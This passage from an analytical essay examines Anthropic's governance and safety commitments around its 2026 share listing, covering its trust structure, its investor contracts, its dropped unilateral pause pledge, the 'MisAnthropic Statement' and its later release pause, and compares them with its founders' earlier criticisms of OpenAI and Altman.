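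If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei because they no longer believed him, but his co-founders and most of the staff sided with him, then on Mowshowitz's reading those supporters could vote to weaken the trust and bring him back. OpenAI's employees achieved something similar in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's would have a formal vote. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the stricter check on paper because no shareholder could overrule it, yet it lost within five days. Anthropic's founders may have concluded that a board cannot hold out against a united staff. They may also have liked a structure in which the staff would probably be on their side.

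### Safety terms given up in a commercial deal

Amodei complained that the Microsoft deal gave Microsoft, an investor, the power to block a merger with a safer rival. Anthropic's share structure protects against this fairly well. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent, and the founders can outvote all other shareholders on general matters.

Backers can influence a company through contracts as well as votes. Microsoft got its veto through the terms of a partnership, and Anthropic's backers also have detailed contracts. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. If Anthropic held back a model for six months and its revenue fell short, some of that money might not arrive. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October and had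 committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it could not absorb such a loss for long.

This is close to Amodei's 2019 warning about OpenAI. Anthropic's rules deal better with an investor who gives orders than with a contract that makes caution expensive. Its share structure also includes nothing like OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause, although TIME credits Amodei with writing most of the charter that contained the clause.

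The publication of these contracts is still a real difference from OpenAI. By his own account, Amodei had to discover Microsoft's veto for himself, whereas Anthropic's shareholders and staff can now read most of the corresponding documents, including the trust agreement, which was secret until the filing.

### A veto over releases

At OpenAI, Amodei wanted his safety team to be able to stop a product. At Anthropic, nobody outside management has that power directly. The trustees have no vote on releases, and the board's safety and risk committee answers to the full board. In October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

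For some years, Anthropic's published safety policy was a partial substitute. It committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Such a rule avoids part of Achiam's objection to making Amodei chief ethics officer, because the company sets the condition for pausing before anyone knows which product it will delay. But Anthropic still judged for itself whether it had met that condition.

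In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company made a similar argument in its October filing, which Mowshowitz reads to mean that slowing down at the frontier has to happen across the industry or not at all.

The argument is reasonable, because a pause by one laboratory may only change who reaches a dangerous capability first. But any company in a race can always make the same argument. Altman could have used it in 2019 to defend the Microsoft deal, because OpenAI might have fallen behind Google without the money. Amodei is unlikely to have accepted it. Amodei's defenders can reply that Anthropic changed a published policy, whereas he accused Altman of lying to him about a contract. This is a good defence against the charge of deceit, but not against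 the charge of weakening a safeguard.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also write that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the organisers cited the February decision.

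In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety objected above all to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week in *AISN #86*.

Some signers had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Musk's AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. That objection does not apply to the economist Oliver Hart or the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and it is hard to apply to Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI. Anthropic's own strategy also supports the charge that it is racing. Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

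Anthropic has replied to such doubts mostly by pointing to its record. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei wrote that the company had made significant progress on its mission, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary by the trust. When Reuters asked about the governance plan in the filing, Anthropic declined to comment.

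Twelve days after the statement, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This counts against the claim that safety is only a brand, since a newly listed company gives up sales by holding back products. But the pause is narrower than a pause in training, and it replaced a standing commitment with a decision that management can reverse. Outsiders again have to trust the chief executive's judgement about when to resume.

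### Anthropic's conduct and Altman's honesty

Someone can believe both that Anthropic has fallen short of its founders' standards and that their complaints about Altman were true. Gary Marcus, who had welcomed The New Yorker's reporting on Altman, signed the statement against Anthropic in November. Mowshowitz is sceptical of Anthropic's governance and does not trust Altman either.

Whether Altman denied a contract provision in June 2019, and whether he lied about it, depends on what he said and knew at the time. Anthropic's record of keeping or breaking its own promises is not evidence on either question. Nor does that record affect the evidence in OpenAI's internal memo that Microsoft had an effective veto over mergers.

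Anthropic's conduct is more relevant to why the founders left. They gave themselves lasting control and dropped a commitment that would have constrained them, which is roughly what a critic would predict if the founders had mainly wanted to be in charge. But people who sincerely feared Altman might also have kept control because they thought they were the safest people to hold it. The trust is harder to explain by ambition alone, because in 2023 the founders did not have to let outsiders choose most of their board.
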